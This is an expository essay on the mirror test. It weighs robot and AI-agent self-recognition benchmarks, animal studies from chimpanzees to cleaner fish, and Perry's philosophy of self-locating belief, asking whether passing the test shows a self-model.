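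An upright mirror fills part of the picture with reflected objects and also puts a solid slab in the robot's workspace. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues replaced the mirrors with matte panels of the same size and position for two of the policies. They published how many matched episodes failed only with the mirror and how many failed only with the panel, so we can calculate how often each policy succeeded with the panel. WALL-OSS, for example, succeeded in 26 of 120 episodes with one mirror. Nine episodes failed only with the mirror and four only with the panel, so it must have succeeded in 26 + 9 − 4, or 31, with the panel.

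| Policy | Surfaces added | Nothing added | Matte panels | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | One | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS | Two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | One | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5 | Two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

Adding a single plain panel lowered WALL-OSS's success rate by 42 points, and making the panel reflective lowered it by only another 4. With two surfaces, reflectivity had a much larger effect, lowering WALL-OSS's success rate by 19 points and Awomo-0.5's by about 33. The overall drops therefore overstate how much the reflections themselves affected these two policies. Liu and colleagues did not run the plain-surface control for Astra, VPP2 or Rex-M1, so it is unknown how much of their drops came from reflections.

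A panel can impair a robot's performance without touching it, for instance by looking unlike anything in its training. Between half and seven-eighths of the failures that occurred with the mirror but not with the panel or the empty workspace involved no contact with either surface, so collisions are only part of the explanation.

Some policies did very badly on the mirrored tabletop, even though it adds no obstacle. In a closer study of three tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8% on the ordinary table to 4.4% on the mirrored one. In 95.6% of the mirrored episodes, its gripper closed on nothing and lifted, which never happened on the ordinary table. Liu and colleagues suggest that robots sometimes aim at a reflected object and sometimes misjudge where the real one is. Both explanations are plausible, but the table's unfamiliar look could also have contributed, and the study did not test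 an unfamiliar, non-reflective tabletop for comparison.

Another experiment shows how easily an observer can misread such failures. A robot had to push away a T-shaped block that stood against a mirror, so that the block and its reflection formed a single outline. In one arrangement, VPP2 hit the mirror about 12 times per episode, as if trying to reach into the glass, and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre. But when the researchers let the robot's arm pass through the simulated mirror, VPP2 separated the block from its reflection in all five attempts, so the mirror had been blocking a push that would otherwise have worked. Astra changed course after touching the mirror and succeeded in all 15 attempts across three arrangements.

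Only one of the experiments required a robot to use a reflection. A screen hid some blocks and cups from the main camera, which could see them only in a mirror. Cameras on the robot's wrists could still see some of them directly. Astra touched the real cups in all five episodes but completed the task only once. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed it. Telling the policies about the mirror did not reliably help.

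Liu and colleagues also tested two other policies on a real robot arm. With an upright mirror, success rates fell from 77.5% to 52.5% for one policy and from 60% to 30% for the other. On a mirrored tabletop, they fell to 27.5% and 10%.

### Why an agent goes to the wrong cube

Suppose a green agent looks in a mirror and then walks to a red cube. An observer might conclude that it didn't recognise itself, but there are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different check:

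| Type of failure | What might have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | The agent saw the green reflection as red, or missed it | Ask what colour the figure in the glass is |
| Spatial reasoning | It knew it was green, headed for the reflection of the green cube and ended up at the red one | Tell it truthfully that it is green, and see where it goes |
| Goal understanding | It thought it should find a cube that differed from its body | Ask it to state the task, or give it an easier version without a mirror |
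| Self-attribution | It took the green figure for another robot | Add a second robot and ask which one it controls |

Ziliotto and colleagues told agents a false colour but never the right one, so the true hint would be especially useful in their experiment. A run with the true hint would measure how often an agent that knows its colour reaches the matching cube, and so how much of a low score is unrelated to mirrors.

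Other benchmarks suggest that vision and spatial reasoning cause many of the errors. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models have difficulty reconciling a reflection's appearance with depth-camera readings, according to Liu and colleagues. *MirrorQA* (2026) tests whether models can tell left from right from the point of view of the person or object in the picture. The best model answered 65.4% of its 5,549 questions correctly, compared with 99.3% for people. A model with this weakness might correctly identify the face in the mirror and still touch the wrong cheek. Testers can avoid this problem by putting the mark in the middle of the forehead.

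Failures that seem to involve the body can also come from missing information. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), nine models steered a simulated human body around rooms. The legs and feet hit something in 28 to 45% of steps, the arms and hands in 20 to 35%, and the head, which is seldom near obstacles, in under 7%. The paper attributes 81% of object-handling failures to poor awareness of the body and concludes that no current vision-language model perceives its own body. But the models received only a first-person view and a text history, with no proprioception or contact signals. People with numb legs also bump into chairs, even though they know the legs are their own. Repeating the test with joint readings and contact signals would show how much of the problem comes from the models themselves.

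Newer models have superseded all the leading ones in the two self-recognition benchmarks. The strongest models in *MirrorBench* date from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026. There seem to be no published results for their successors on either benchmark. GPT-6 Astra also has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was one of several recent models that controlled a simulated humanoid in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The models did ten household and industrial tasks after practising and writing their own notes and code. These tasks don't test self-recognition, but a model that does them well should lose fewer points for failing to walk to a cube. The zeros in *MirrorBench* are best read as showing how certain 2025 models behaved with a certain prompt.

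As models get better at seeing and moving, the basic colour test will become less useful, because more of them will be able to pass by naming the colour of the only robot in sight. Anyone repeating the test could replace the mirror with a window in some episodes and put a robot of a different colour behind it. An agent that named that robot's colour as its own would be making the same mistake as Ada, who took Ben's face for her reflection.

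## Does passing require a self-model?

An agent that the window didn't fool would have shown that it can tell its own body from another. It would not have shown how it does this, or what it stores about its body. The usual argument from a pass to a self-model has three premises:

1. The subject used the mirror to find the mark.
2. It could do so only by taking the image to show its own body.
3. To take the image that way, it needed a self-model, and not just learned links between felt and seen movement.

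If all three premises are true, a subject that passes has a self-model. Psychologists have disputed each premise, mostly with evidence from animals, and most of their objections also apply to machines.

### Gallup's self-concept and Mitchell's matching

Gallup draws a stronger conclusion than this argument does. Boyle reports in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* that Gallup defines self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention, and that he thinks it brings a sense of identity, of continuity over time and of agency. On his account, animals acquire their sense of identity by living with others, and can then use their own experience to work out what others are thinking. As evidence for the social part, Anderson and Gallup cite the finding that chimpanzees raised in isolation from an early age showed no signs of self-recognition, while wild-born chimpanzees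 raised in groups did. But isolation probably harms young chimpanzees in many ways, so this is weak evidence about the sense of self in particular.

Boyle objects that a mirror task doesn't involve the subject's knowledge of its own mind. A chimpanzee may have to match what it feels with what it sees, but it doesn't have to think about feeling or seeing. It also doesn't need a sense of having existed yesterday to find a red spot on its brow.

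Robert Mitchell, whose two theories Hoffmann and colleagues drew on for their robot, tries to explain self-recognition without a self-concept. In *Kinesthetic-visual matching and the self-concept as explanations of mirror-self-recognition* (1997), he calls Gallup's model incoherent and argues that its predictions are inaccurate. His own inductive theory relies mainly on kinesthetic-visual matching. As Boyle explains it, feedback from the muscles and joints gives the subject a moving mental image of its body, which may be little more than an outline.

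Suppose a chimpanzee bends its left arm behind its head, where it can't see the arm. The feeling of the posture produces a mental image of a body with one arm bent. The figure in the mirror has the same outline, and the outline changes whenever the chimpanzee moves. If the chimpanzee also knows that mirrors show what is in front of them, it can infer that the figure is an image of its own body.

The mental image Mitchell describes could qualify as a self-model. It would have to show how the chimpanzee's body looks in postures the chimpanzee has never seen, and change if the chimpanzee lost a finger. Mitchell says the subject need not reflect on this image, and the definition of a self-model doesn't require reflection either. His inductive theory therefore somewhat supports the third premise, even though he rejects Gallup's self-concept.

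Boyle's main objection is that monkeys should recognise themselves if recognition required only knowledge of one's appearance and an understanding of mirrors. They can see much of their own bodies, and they can learn to find food with a mirror. Mitchell can reply that seeing one's body is different from knowing how a felt movement looks. This reply fits an experiment that Anderson and Gallup describe, in which chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys had to reach for hidden food while watching their hand in a mirror. The chimpanzees did it easily, but the monkeys threatened the hand as it neared the food. The monkeys had seen their hands all their lives, so they probably failed to connect the hand in the mirror with the one they felt moving.

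### Did the mirror cause the touching?

Heyes challenged the first premise in 1994 by suggesting that chimpanzees touched themselves less before the mirror was introduced because the anaesthetic was still wearing off. This would matter only in a species that touches its face often, since recovery would add few touches in other species. In one comparison Heyes cites, chimpanzees touched their faces about six times in five minutes, and monkeys 0.3 times.

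The increase in touching is often smaller than Gallup's 25-fold result suggests. Heyes collected counts from three later experiments, by Calhoun and Thompson, Povinelli and colleagues, and Swartz and Evans. In each experiment, the researchers watched the chimpanzees for half an hour without a mirror and half an hour with one.

| Experiment | Chimpanzees | Average touches without mirror | Average touches with mirror |
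|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and Thompson | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Povinelli and colleagues | 30 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Swartz and Evans | 11 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

In the largest experiment, the standard deviations were 3.7 touches without the mirror and 8.0 with it. If each animal's two counts were unrelated, the average increase of 1.4 would have a standard error of about 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance. However, many chimpanzees never recognise themselves, so it is hard to detect the ones that do from an average over all of them. If six of the 30 touched their marks seven more times each and the rest didn't change, the average would also rise by 1.4.

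Gallup and colleagues (1995), in *Further Reflections on Self-Recognition in Primates*, gave seven replies, including that some apes had passed without anaesthesia. Heyes answered that in most of those cases the animals could have felt the mark or noticed someone applying it. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) gave a better reply in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*. They tested her predictions directly and reported that the data contradicted them. Their chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively, whereas an animal waking from anaesthesia should touch its whole face more and has no reason to prefer the painted side.

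Heyes also asked that no one be present during the test, since an observer might unintentionally encourage the animal, and that the people counting touches on the video not know where the mark is. Machines don't need an anaesthetic, but they can still succeed by luck or with the help of a revealing prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often chose the right cube even without a mirror, so not all of its successes with a mirror support the first premise.

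### Finding the mark without recognising the image

Even a subject that does use the mirror might not take the image to show its own body. Heyes argued in a 1996 reply to Mitchell that, to use a mirror, an animal needs only to guide its actions by visual feedback from an unusual place. People do this when they move a mouse on a desk and watch the cursor on a screen. On her view, an animal could use what it sees in the mirror without any idea why the information is there.

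Boyle answers that monkeys can control a cursor too, and that Japanese macaques have learned to guide a hand they could see only in a mirror, yet they still failed tests of self-recognition. Being able to use displaced feedback is therefore not sufficient for passing. The macaques may have failed because they had no reason to touch the mark or no way of finding it on their faces, so their failure doesn't show that they lacked self-recognition.

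In 1981, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner tried to show that training alone could enable a pigeon to pass the mirror test. Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness* describes the training. The pigeons learned to peck at dots they could see on their own bodies and, separately, to look at a dot in a mirror and then peck at its real position on the wall. The researchers then put a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib that hid it from direct view. With the mirror uncovered, the pigeons pecked towards the dot. Skinner's group concluded that the training explained this behavior without a self-concept.

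Two learned skills seem to be enough for a pigeon to pass the mirror test: pecking dots, and treating a dot in the mirror as a sign of a dot somewhere nearby. A pigeon with both skills will peck at a dot on its own breast without having to identify the bird in the mirror as itself.

At least one later attempt to repeat the experiment failed, but a summary by Behaviorist Book Club reports that another succeeded with two pigeons. According to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, Uchino and Watanabe, who ran this replication, first rewarded the birds for pecking a mark in the chamber and then for pecking the same mark on their own bodies. A single clear exception is enough to refute the second premise, that a subject can find the mark only by taking the image as its own, though two birds would be too few to show how often the training works.

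Anderson and Gallup reply that such training merely simulates self-recognition, and they say the same about programming robots, citing Gold and Scassellati's work with Nico. They are right that a trained pigeon doesn't show how an untrained chimpanzee passes. However, their reply limits the second premise to untrained subjects, which excludes most machines. The Nao robot's builders taught it to move its hand to places in the image, much as Epstein's group taught the pigeons to find places on a wall, and neither Nao nor the pigeons had to identify the image.

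Pentti Haikonen, an engineer who works on machine consciousness, argued in 2007 that very simple machinery can pass a mirror test. For example, a box could have a lamp, a camera and a windscreen wiper on its front. The lamp blinks in a random pattern. The wiper runs if the camera sees a box with a red patch and a lamp blinking in the same pattern.

This box would wipe off a red mark when it was in front of a mirror, but not when there was no mirror. It would also ignore a marked box of the same make, because that box's lamp would blink differently. The box has no self-model, although one could reasonably say that it takes the image to be its own, since it checks whose lamp it is seeing. It can't predict where its wiper will be, and if someone bent the wiper so that it missed the mark, the box would keep wiping the wrong place. The box is therefore a counterexample to the third premise.

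A tester could make the task harder by requiring the machine to touch only the mark. The designer could then add a table that converts positions in the image into wiper angles. The table would work as long as neither the mirror nor the wiper changed, but like a factory robot's calibration table, it would not correct itself.

### What the trained monkeys learned

Rhesus monkeys normally fail the mark test, so studying those that pass after training may help researchers identify what was missing. Liangtang Chang and colleagues reported the first such experiment in 2015. They restrained monkeys in a chair in front of a mirror, shone a laser strong enough to irritate the skin on their faces, and gave them food for touching the spot. Anderson and Gallup note that the training took up to 38 days and thousands of trials. Afterwards, the monkeys touched marks on their faces that they saw in the mirror.

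Critics called this conditioning. Anderson and Gallup point out that the monkeys also touched laser spots on the cage wall, and suggest that the monkeys treated their bodies as another surface where touching a spot might get them food. The two also consider the monkeys' other behaviour at the mirror simple and stereotyped compared with a chimpanzee's.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017), whose researchers ran the experiment, says the team redesigned the training in response to this criticism. In the 2017 version, the monkeys learned to touch a harmless light spot on a board beside them, which they could see only in the mirror. After several weeks, the researchers moved the spot to the face, where they had never trained the monkeys to touch it. The academy reports that all three monkeys touched the right area. It says they also passed a standard mark test in their home cage and used the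 mirror there to look at parts of their bodies they couldn't normally see, while untrained monkeys did not.

The monkeys may still have treated the spot on the face as one more place to touch. If a monkey had learned from the board how places in the mirror correspond to places in the room, it could use the same skill to reach its face. But this doesn't easily explain why the monkeys inspected other parts of their bodies when no spot was there. *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque* describes a similar result without rewards for touching the body. An experimenter touched a Japanese macaque and moved its limbs while it sat in front of a mirror. After two weeks, the macaque touched laser spots and groomed parts of its body that it could see only in the mirror. The study involved only one animal, but it makes conditioning with food a less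 likely explanation.

The monkeys probably had a self-model before training. An untrained macaque can already scratch its face in the dark, leap to a branch it has never tried, and change how it walks after hurting a leg. It must therefore have stored information that predicts the results of its movements and can be corrected. Training seems to add the link between this information and the mirror. If so, a self-model may have helped the trained monkeys pass, but it doesn't distinguish them from monkeys that fail.

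This weakens the case for treating a pass as evidence of a self-model. A pass is evidence only if subjects with a self-model pass more often than subjects without one. Nearly all macaques may have a self-model, yet nearly all fail without training. The box with the wiper would pass without a self-model, while Chen and colleagues' robot arm has one but was never built to use a mirror.

### Cleaner fish and their photographs

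The objections so far suggest that a subject could pass using little more than learned associations. The most interesting evidence that some animals do more than match their own movements to those of the reflection comes from research on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish.

Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, showed photographs to ten fish before and after they passed a mirror test. Before they had seen a mirror, the fish often attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. Afterwards, they attacked strangers as before but became less aggressive towards their own photographs. The researchers also made composite pictures to find out which part mattered:

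| Photograph | Aggression after the mirror test |
|---|---|
| Own face and own body | Fell |
| Own face and stranger's body | Fell |
| Stranger's face and own body | Remained |
| Stranger's face and stranger's body | Remained |

A photograph doesn't move, so the fish could not have recognised it by contingency tracking and must have remembered the face. However, they might have remembered it as a harmless neighbour's. After days with a mirror, a fish has seen one face many times without being bitten, and it could stop attacking that face without thinking of it as its own.

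Kohda and colleagues ran a mark test with photographs. Fish scraped their own throats after seeing a picture of themselves with a throat mark, but not after seeing a marked stranger. Familiarity alone doesn't predict this result, but a fish might check itself after seeing what looks like a parasite on any familiar fish. A picture of a marked tank-mate would be a useful further control.

A fish could also remember its own face without having a self-model. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* lists several fish species that recognise other individuals by their faces, and a cleaner fish could store its own face in the same way. Like the robot that compares a serial number with one in its memory, the fish would know what it looks like without being able to predict how its body will move. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with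 mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, argue that the fish also form a mental image of their size. That would be closer to a self-model, since a fish could use it to judge whether it would win a fight.

### How quickly the fish pass

Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, studied when self-recognition begins. Earlier researchers couldn't tell because they had let animals live with a mirror for days before marking them. Sogawa and colleagues anaesthetised nine fish that had never seen a mirror and injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat. The next morning they filmed the fish for 20 minutes without a mirror, then uncovered a mirror and left it in view for five days.

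Seven of the nine fish first attacked their reflection, for a median of about nine minutes. All nine then made what the researchers regard as contingency tests, such as lining up with the reflection and watching it while swimming away. This stage lasted a median of 14 minutes, though one fish continued for over two hours. Six of the nine scraped their throats on a rock within two hours of first seeing the mirror, the fastest after about half an hour. A seventh did so later, and two never did. Among the fish that scraped, the first attempt came after the last contingency test, by a median of about 10 minutes.

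The fish's speed doesn't show that they were self-aware before they met the mirror. Sogawa and colleagues argue that it does, because associative learning would take longer, but an animal can learn some associations from a single experience, and the fish may already have had most of what they needed. Nico, which had learned the timing of its arm beforehand, needed only one movement to classify its reflection as "self".

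The order of events is more informative. The fish began scraping after they had apparently tested the reflection and stopped. If scraping were just a nervous response to the mirror, it should have begun earlier, during the attacks, when the fish were most agitated. On later days, three fish picked up bits of shrimp, dropped them beside the glass and followed them down. Sogawa and colleagues think they were exploring how the mirror reflects other objects, but it could also have been play or an odd way of feeding.

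This experiment had no unmarked fish and no marked fish kept without a mirror for the same length of time, so it relies on earlier work for its controls. In the best of these controls, Kohda's team reported that 14 of 14 fish scraped a brown mark only when they had a mirror. But *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022) acknowledges that the team injected the mark, which might have irritated the skin. A fish might scrape if it felt a slight itch and then saw a spot, even if neither alone would be enough. The paper also concedes that each of the team's experiments probably has another explanation, but argues that these explanations become less convincing as more are needed.

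In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal was not persuaded by the first fish results. He found it speculative to interpret the fish's movements at the mirror, such as swimming upside down, as tests of the reflection. Fish also have no hands to touch a mark with, so observers have to judge whether a fish scraping its throat on a rock is aiming at the mark. The later photograph tests address part of this criticism because they compare how the same fish respond to different pictures.

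### Why failing proves little

Children can fail the mark test for reasons unrelated to their self-models. Kärtner and colleagues (2012), cited by Anderson and Gallup, compared toddlers from four cultural settings and linked differences in performance largely to how much caretakers emphasised the child's independence. In several cultures, many children freeze in front of the mirror instead of reaching for the mark. Freezing is no reason to think they don't know where their own noses are, since they may be shy or waiting for an adult to explain the spot on their face.

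A gorilla called Mopie failed the mirror test in one study and did better in another, where researchers had first taught him to trade coloured stickers for food. When he then saw a sticker on his head in a mirror, he took it off and traded it. The training gave him a motive, but he also learned from it that stickers on his body were worth finding.

Other failures are more informative because the animals had a motive to get the mark. Researchers marked marmosets with chocolate cream to make sure they would want it, and some tried to lick it off the mirror. They could see the chocolate but didn't connect it with their own heads. Gibbons marked with cake icing failed too. A similar check for a language-model agent would be to offer it a reward for cleaning its avatar and see whether it moves the avatar's hand towards the mirror.

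Sogawa and colleagues also list animals, including pigs and rhesus monkeys, that have used a mirror as a tool but failed the mark test. They suggest that the test missed self-recognition in these animals, because the fish in their own study explored the mirror only after scraping their throats. But the order in which one species learns two things doesn't show that one depends on the other. A monkey could use a mirror to find food without recognising itself, just as a driver can watch the lorry behind in the rear-view mirror without seeing their own face.

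### Tests that separate the explanations

A tester can find out what a subject relies on by changing one thing at a time. The table compares subjects that rely on contingency tracking, a remembered appearance or a self-model.

| Change to the test | Contingency tracking | Remembered appearance | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a still photograph | Fails | Passes | Passes only if the model includes appearance |
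| Delay the reflection by a second | Fails until it learns the delay | Passes | Can still match the shapes of movements |
| Lock a joint | Little effect | Little effect | Makes errors, then corrects them |
| Add a limb | Accepts it once it moves on command | Finds it unfamiliar | Learns its shape and can then plan with it |
| Ask where the hand will be before it moves | Can't answer | Can't answer | Can answer |
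| Disable the suspected self-model | No effect | No effect | Recognition gets worse |

Subjects may combine these methods, so a single result will seldom show which ones they used. A fish might use movement to learn which face is its own and then recognise that face in a photograph. Testing the fish with photographs before it has seen a mirror, as Kohda and colleagues did, helps separate the two stages.

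Anderson and Gallup (2011), in *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, report that capuchin monkeys distinguished live video of themselves from video delayed by one second, but showed no explicit signs of self-recognition. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive-visual contingency*, found that five-month-old infants could tell a live display of their own movements from one that didn't match them, even when they couldn't see their bodies directly. Infants of that age are about a year from passing the mark test. Tracking the match between their own movements and an image is therefore not enough for either species to pass, though it may be part of passing.

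Distorting mirrors change how the image looks, but it still moves when the viewer does. Anderson and Gallup describe an experiment in which six chimpanzees that had passed the mark test first saw themselves in convex, concave and three-panelled mirrors. The chimpanzees again used the reflections to inspect themselves. They can't have been comparing the image with an exact memory of their appearance, but they could have relied on the timing of its movements or on a flexible idea of their own shape.

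In one experiment, researchers secretly altered infants' clothing before marking them for the mirror test. The infants did worse on the test, but improved after they had a chance to see what they were wearing. Boyle reports that Suddendorf and Butler take this as evidence that infants compare the reflection with a stored expectation of their appearance, which they can update. If so, the infants have at least one feature of a self-model. But clothes don't change how an arm moves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether infants predict their own movements. A splint on one elbow would test that better because it would change how the arm moves.

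Doctors have come close to disabling the suspected self-model in people by using the drug sodium amobarbital to put one half of the brain to sleep temporarily. Anderson and Gallup report that when the right half was asleep, people often mistook their own hand for someone else's. In another study, people saw a picture that blended their own face with a famous person's. They reported seeing the famous person when the right half was asleep and themselves when the left half was. This suggests that the right half contributes to self-recognition, but putting half the brain to sleep also affects attention, memory and much else.

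Researchers can disable parts of a machine much more precisely, but have rarely done so in mirror experiments. The next table shows which tests have been run on the main systems.

| System | Mirror | Delayed or altered feedback | Changed body or added part | Prediction of untried movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nico (2007) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takeno's e-puck robots (2010) | Yes | Yes, in the cable to a second robot | No | No |
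| Nico (2012) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TIAGo (2020) | Yes | Partly, from a person copying it | No | Yes, for one reflection |
| Nao (2020) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Four-legged robot (2006) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues' arm (2021) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues' arm (2023) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wheeled robot (2025) | No | No | No | No |
| Models in *MirrorBench* (2026) | Yes | No | No | No |
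| Models in *MIRROR on the Wall* (2026) | Yes | No | No | No |

Some robots adapted to changed bodies and others faced mirrors, but researchers never tested the same robot on both. None of these experiments tested whether a machine could recognise itself in a still photograph, or disabled a suspected self-model during a mirror test. The experiment that came closest to disabling one removed Gemini's summary of its earlier answers, but the summary was a written record of guesses, so removing it tested the model's memory more than its knowledge of a body.

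The missing experiment would be fairly simple with a simulated humanoid. The agent would first learn to find marks on its face with a mirror. The tester would then lengthen the agent's forearm by 10 cm, cover the mirror and ask it to touch its nose. An agent with an uncorrected model would overshoot. After a few attempts, the tester would uncover the mirror and put a mark on the agent's forehead. If what the agent had learned about its longer arm carried over to this task, it would be using stored information about its body to pass. To confirm this, the tester could erase that information from a copy of the agent and check that the copy could still see the mark but no longer reach it.

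### Is a rich forward model a self-model?

The third premise contrasts a self-model with learned links between felt and seen movement. But Chen and colleagues' robot arm learned its self-model from such links, by pairing joint angles with images. A forward model would meet the definition of a self-model if it predicted every part of the body in every posture and updated when the body changed. On this view, Nico's two probabilities, TIAGo's predictions of one reflected hand and the arm's model of its complete shape differ only in how much they predict.

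There is also a difference in how systems organise what they have learned. Let *q* stand for a robot's joint angles. The function *f* gives the position of its body in space, and *g* converts those positions into places in the mirror image:

predicted image = *g*(*f*(*q*))

A robot can learn *f* and *g* separately, or it can learn a single function *h* that maps joint angles directly to the image, as TIAGo did. As long as the mirror and the body stay the same, both kinds of robot can make identical predictions, and an ordinary mark test can't distinguish them.

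Tilting the mirror changes only *g*. Three numbers describe a flat mirror's position, two for its angle and one for its distance, and a robot that can locate its hand can calculate them from a few sightings of the hand's reflection. A robot that has learned only *h* may have to relearn its predictions for every posture. Lengthening the robot's forearm changes only *f*, so a robot that stores *f* and *g* separately can keep using the same *g*.

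A tester can therefore measure the degree of self-modelling by changing the mirror or the body and counting how many new examples the robot needs before its predictions are accurate again. A network that had practised with thousands of mirrors and bodies might recover quickly without storing *f* and *g* in separate places. It would still have a self-model, since the definition depends on what the stored information can be used for. The third premise is then true only of tests that vary the mirror and the body enough to require a self-model. The standard test uses one mirror and one body, so the box with the wiper could pass it.

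De Waal also thinks that self-awareness comes in degrees, and results with pigeons give this view some support. In *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons*, Wittek, Matsui and colleagues (2021) let eight pigeons feed beside either a mirror or a transparent panel with a strange pigeon behind it. The pigeons preened about 7.5 times per session next to the stranger and 5.2 times next to the mirror, and were also less active at the mirror. Wittek and colleagues conclude that pigeons don't take their reflection for an ordinary pigeon, although they don't recognise themselves. The birds may have noticed that the reflection moved exactly as they did. But a live pigeon also makes its own sounds, which could explain some of the difference.

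A single scale from pigeons to people would still be misleading, because an animal or robot can have one of the abilities involved without the others. A cleaner fish may remember its face without being able to predict where its fin will be after a turn it has never made. Chen and colleagues' robot arm can plan a path around a block, but it would not be able to use a photograph of itself.

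## Does a model of one's body count as representing oneself?

A self-model has to predict how a body will move and adjust when the body changes, but it doesn't have to register whose body it is. The last step from the mirror test to self-representation therefore requires a separate claim, that a system with a self-model represents itself as itself. Two well-known mistakes show how someone can have true beliefs about themselves without representing themselves as themselves.

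### The man on the bus and the trail of sugar

The physicist Ernst Mach, in *The Analysis of Sensations*, recalls mistaking his own reflection for a stranger. He had climbed into an omnibus after a tiring night on a train, saw a man in a large mirror at the far end, and thought, "What a shabby pedagogue that is, that has just entered." He concluded that he knew the look of his profession better than his own appearance.

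Perry (1998), in *The Self*, breaks the episode into three thoughts:

1. That man is a shabby pedagogue.
2. I am that man.
3. I am a shabby pedagogue.

Mach's first thought was a true belief about Mach, but he only had what we normally call self-knowledge when he reached the third. Perry points out that the difference affects what Mach could do. He would have had to walk down the bus to see whether the shabby man had lint on his vest, but he could check his own vest by lowering his head, and then brush off any lint with a movement that each of us can use only on our own vest.

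Perry made a similar mistake in a supermarket. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he describes following a trail of sugar around a tall counter to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but although he was that shopper, he stopped only when he thought, "I am making a mess."

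No description can replace the "I". If Perry had believed that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making a mess, he would have looked in his cart only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. In another version of his example, there are mirrors at the ends of the counter. Perry sees his reflection, takes it for the messy shopper, and says, "He is making a mess." The statement is true and is about Perry, but he doesn't realize it is about him, so he speeds up instead of looking in his cart.

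Perry concludes that we must distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will check their own cart, although each believes something about a different person. Another shopper who thinks "Perry is making a mess" believes the same thing about Perry as he does, but has no reason to check their own cart.

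### Unit 7

Suppose ten identical robots work in a warehouse. Ceiling cameras follow them all, and each robot stores a detailed model of each of the ten. The model of unit 7 predicts to the millimetre where unit 7's arm will go, and it changes when a wheel wears down. Unit 7 stores this model, so it has a self-model in the functional sense, but the other nine robots store the same model.

A crate slides towards unit 7. Unit 7 calculates that the crate will hit unit 7, records a warning for that robot, and goes on stacking boxes. Like Mach when he saw the shabby man, it does not recognise that the one in view is itself. More detail in the model would not help, because the other nine robots could store the same detail.

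In *You are not the person you see in the mirror*, Zilbergerts says that many AI researchers call a system self-aware if it contains a model of itself and can access and convey information about it. Unit 7 meets this definition but stays in the path of the crate, which counts against the definition.

Adding the sentence "I am unit 7" may not fix this, as Anderson and Perlis show in *The roots of self-awareness*. They imagine a robot called JP-B4 that is leaking oil. Its program contains a rule that a leaking robot needs repair, and a procedure for finding the robot, grabbing it and towing it to the repair shop. If JP-B4 concludes "I am leaking oil", it searches for a robot called "I" and reports that it can't find one.

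They then change the procedure so that the robot drives itself to the shop whenever the name is "JP-B4" and tows the named robot in every other case. The name "JP-B4" now has the role that "I" has for Perry. The robot can also use "I" correctly in conversation, but the word plays no part in getting it repaired. Anderson and Perlis conclude that a symbol's connection to action is what matters, whatever the symbol looks like. Perry agrees that the thought does not require the word "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), he complains that many readers took him to mean that people need a sort of inner "I". He meant only that the word conveys something to listeners that a name would not.

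Unit 7 therefore needs a rule that turns plans for unit 7 into movements of its own wheels. This rule would get it out of the way, but it would fail on any other robot, like the program that printed "that is me" whenever it detected the number 4471. Perry observes that millions of creatures share a design that avoids this problem. We all scratch our backs in the same way, and each of us relieves our own itch. Robots can also share a design if each one makes a few random movements, finds which of the ten models matches its own joint readings, and uses that model to protect itself.

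| What the program contains | Unit 7, when a crate heads for unit 7 | Unit 8 with a copy, when a crate heads for unit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Models of all ten robots | Stays put | Stays put |
| Also the sentence "I am unit 7", which no rule uses | Can report "I am in danger", but stays put | Stays put |
| Also a rule that sends plans for unit 7 to its own wheels | Moves | Stays put |
| Instead, a rule that finds the model matching its own joint readings and sends plans for that robot to its own wheels | Moves | Moves |

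The link between a name and an action can lie outside the model. Van Leeuwen (2012), in *Perry on Self-Knowledge*, describes a man who hears an airport announcement calling John Perry to a counter, and walks over. Van Leeuwen says the man must believe he is John Perry. If unit 7 broadcast its warning by radio, and its receiver acted on every message addressed to 7, unit 7 would roll clear too. But this would require only a fixed address in the receiver. We credit the man with a belief because he would use it in many other ways, for instance when he signs a form or hears gossip about John Perry.

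### Is guiding action enough?

The last row of the table suggests that a model represents a body as one's own if it directly guides one's actions. This simple proposal explains why Perry stopped when he did, and it doesn't require language.

However, it seems to apply to almost any controlled machine. Chen and colleagues' arm has only one model of a body, and its planning program uses that model to move the arm. A factory robot's calibration table guides its motors just as directly. This probably wouldn't trouble Perry, who argues that an animal's perceptions inform it about its own surroundings without an inner word marking them as its own. The arm's model may be first-personal in the same undemanding sense, because of how the arm uses it. The arm can't make Mach's mistake, but only because it never has to pick out its own body from several.

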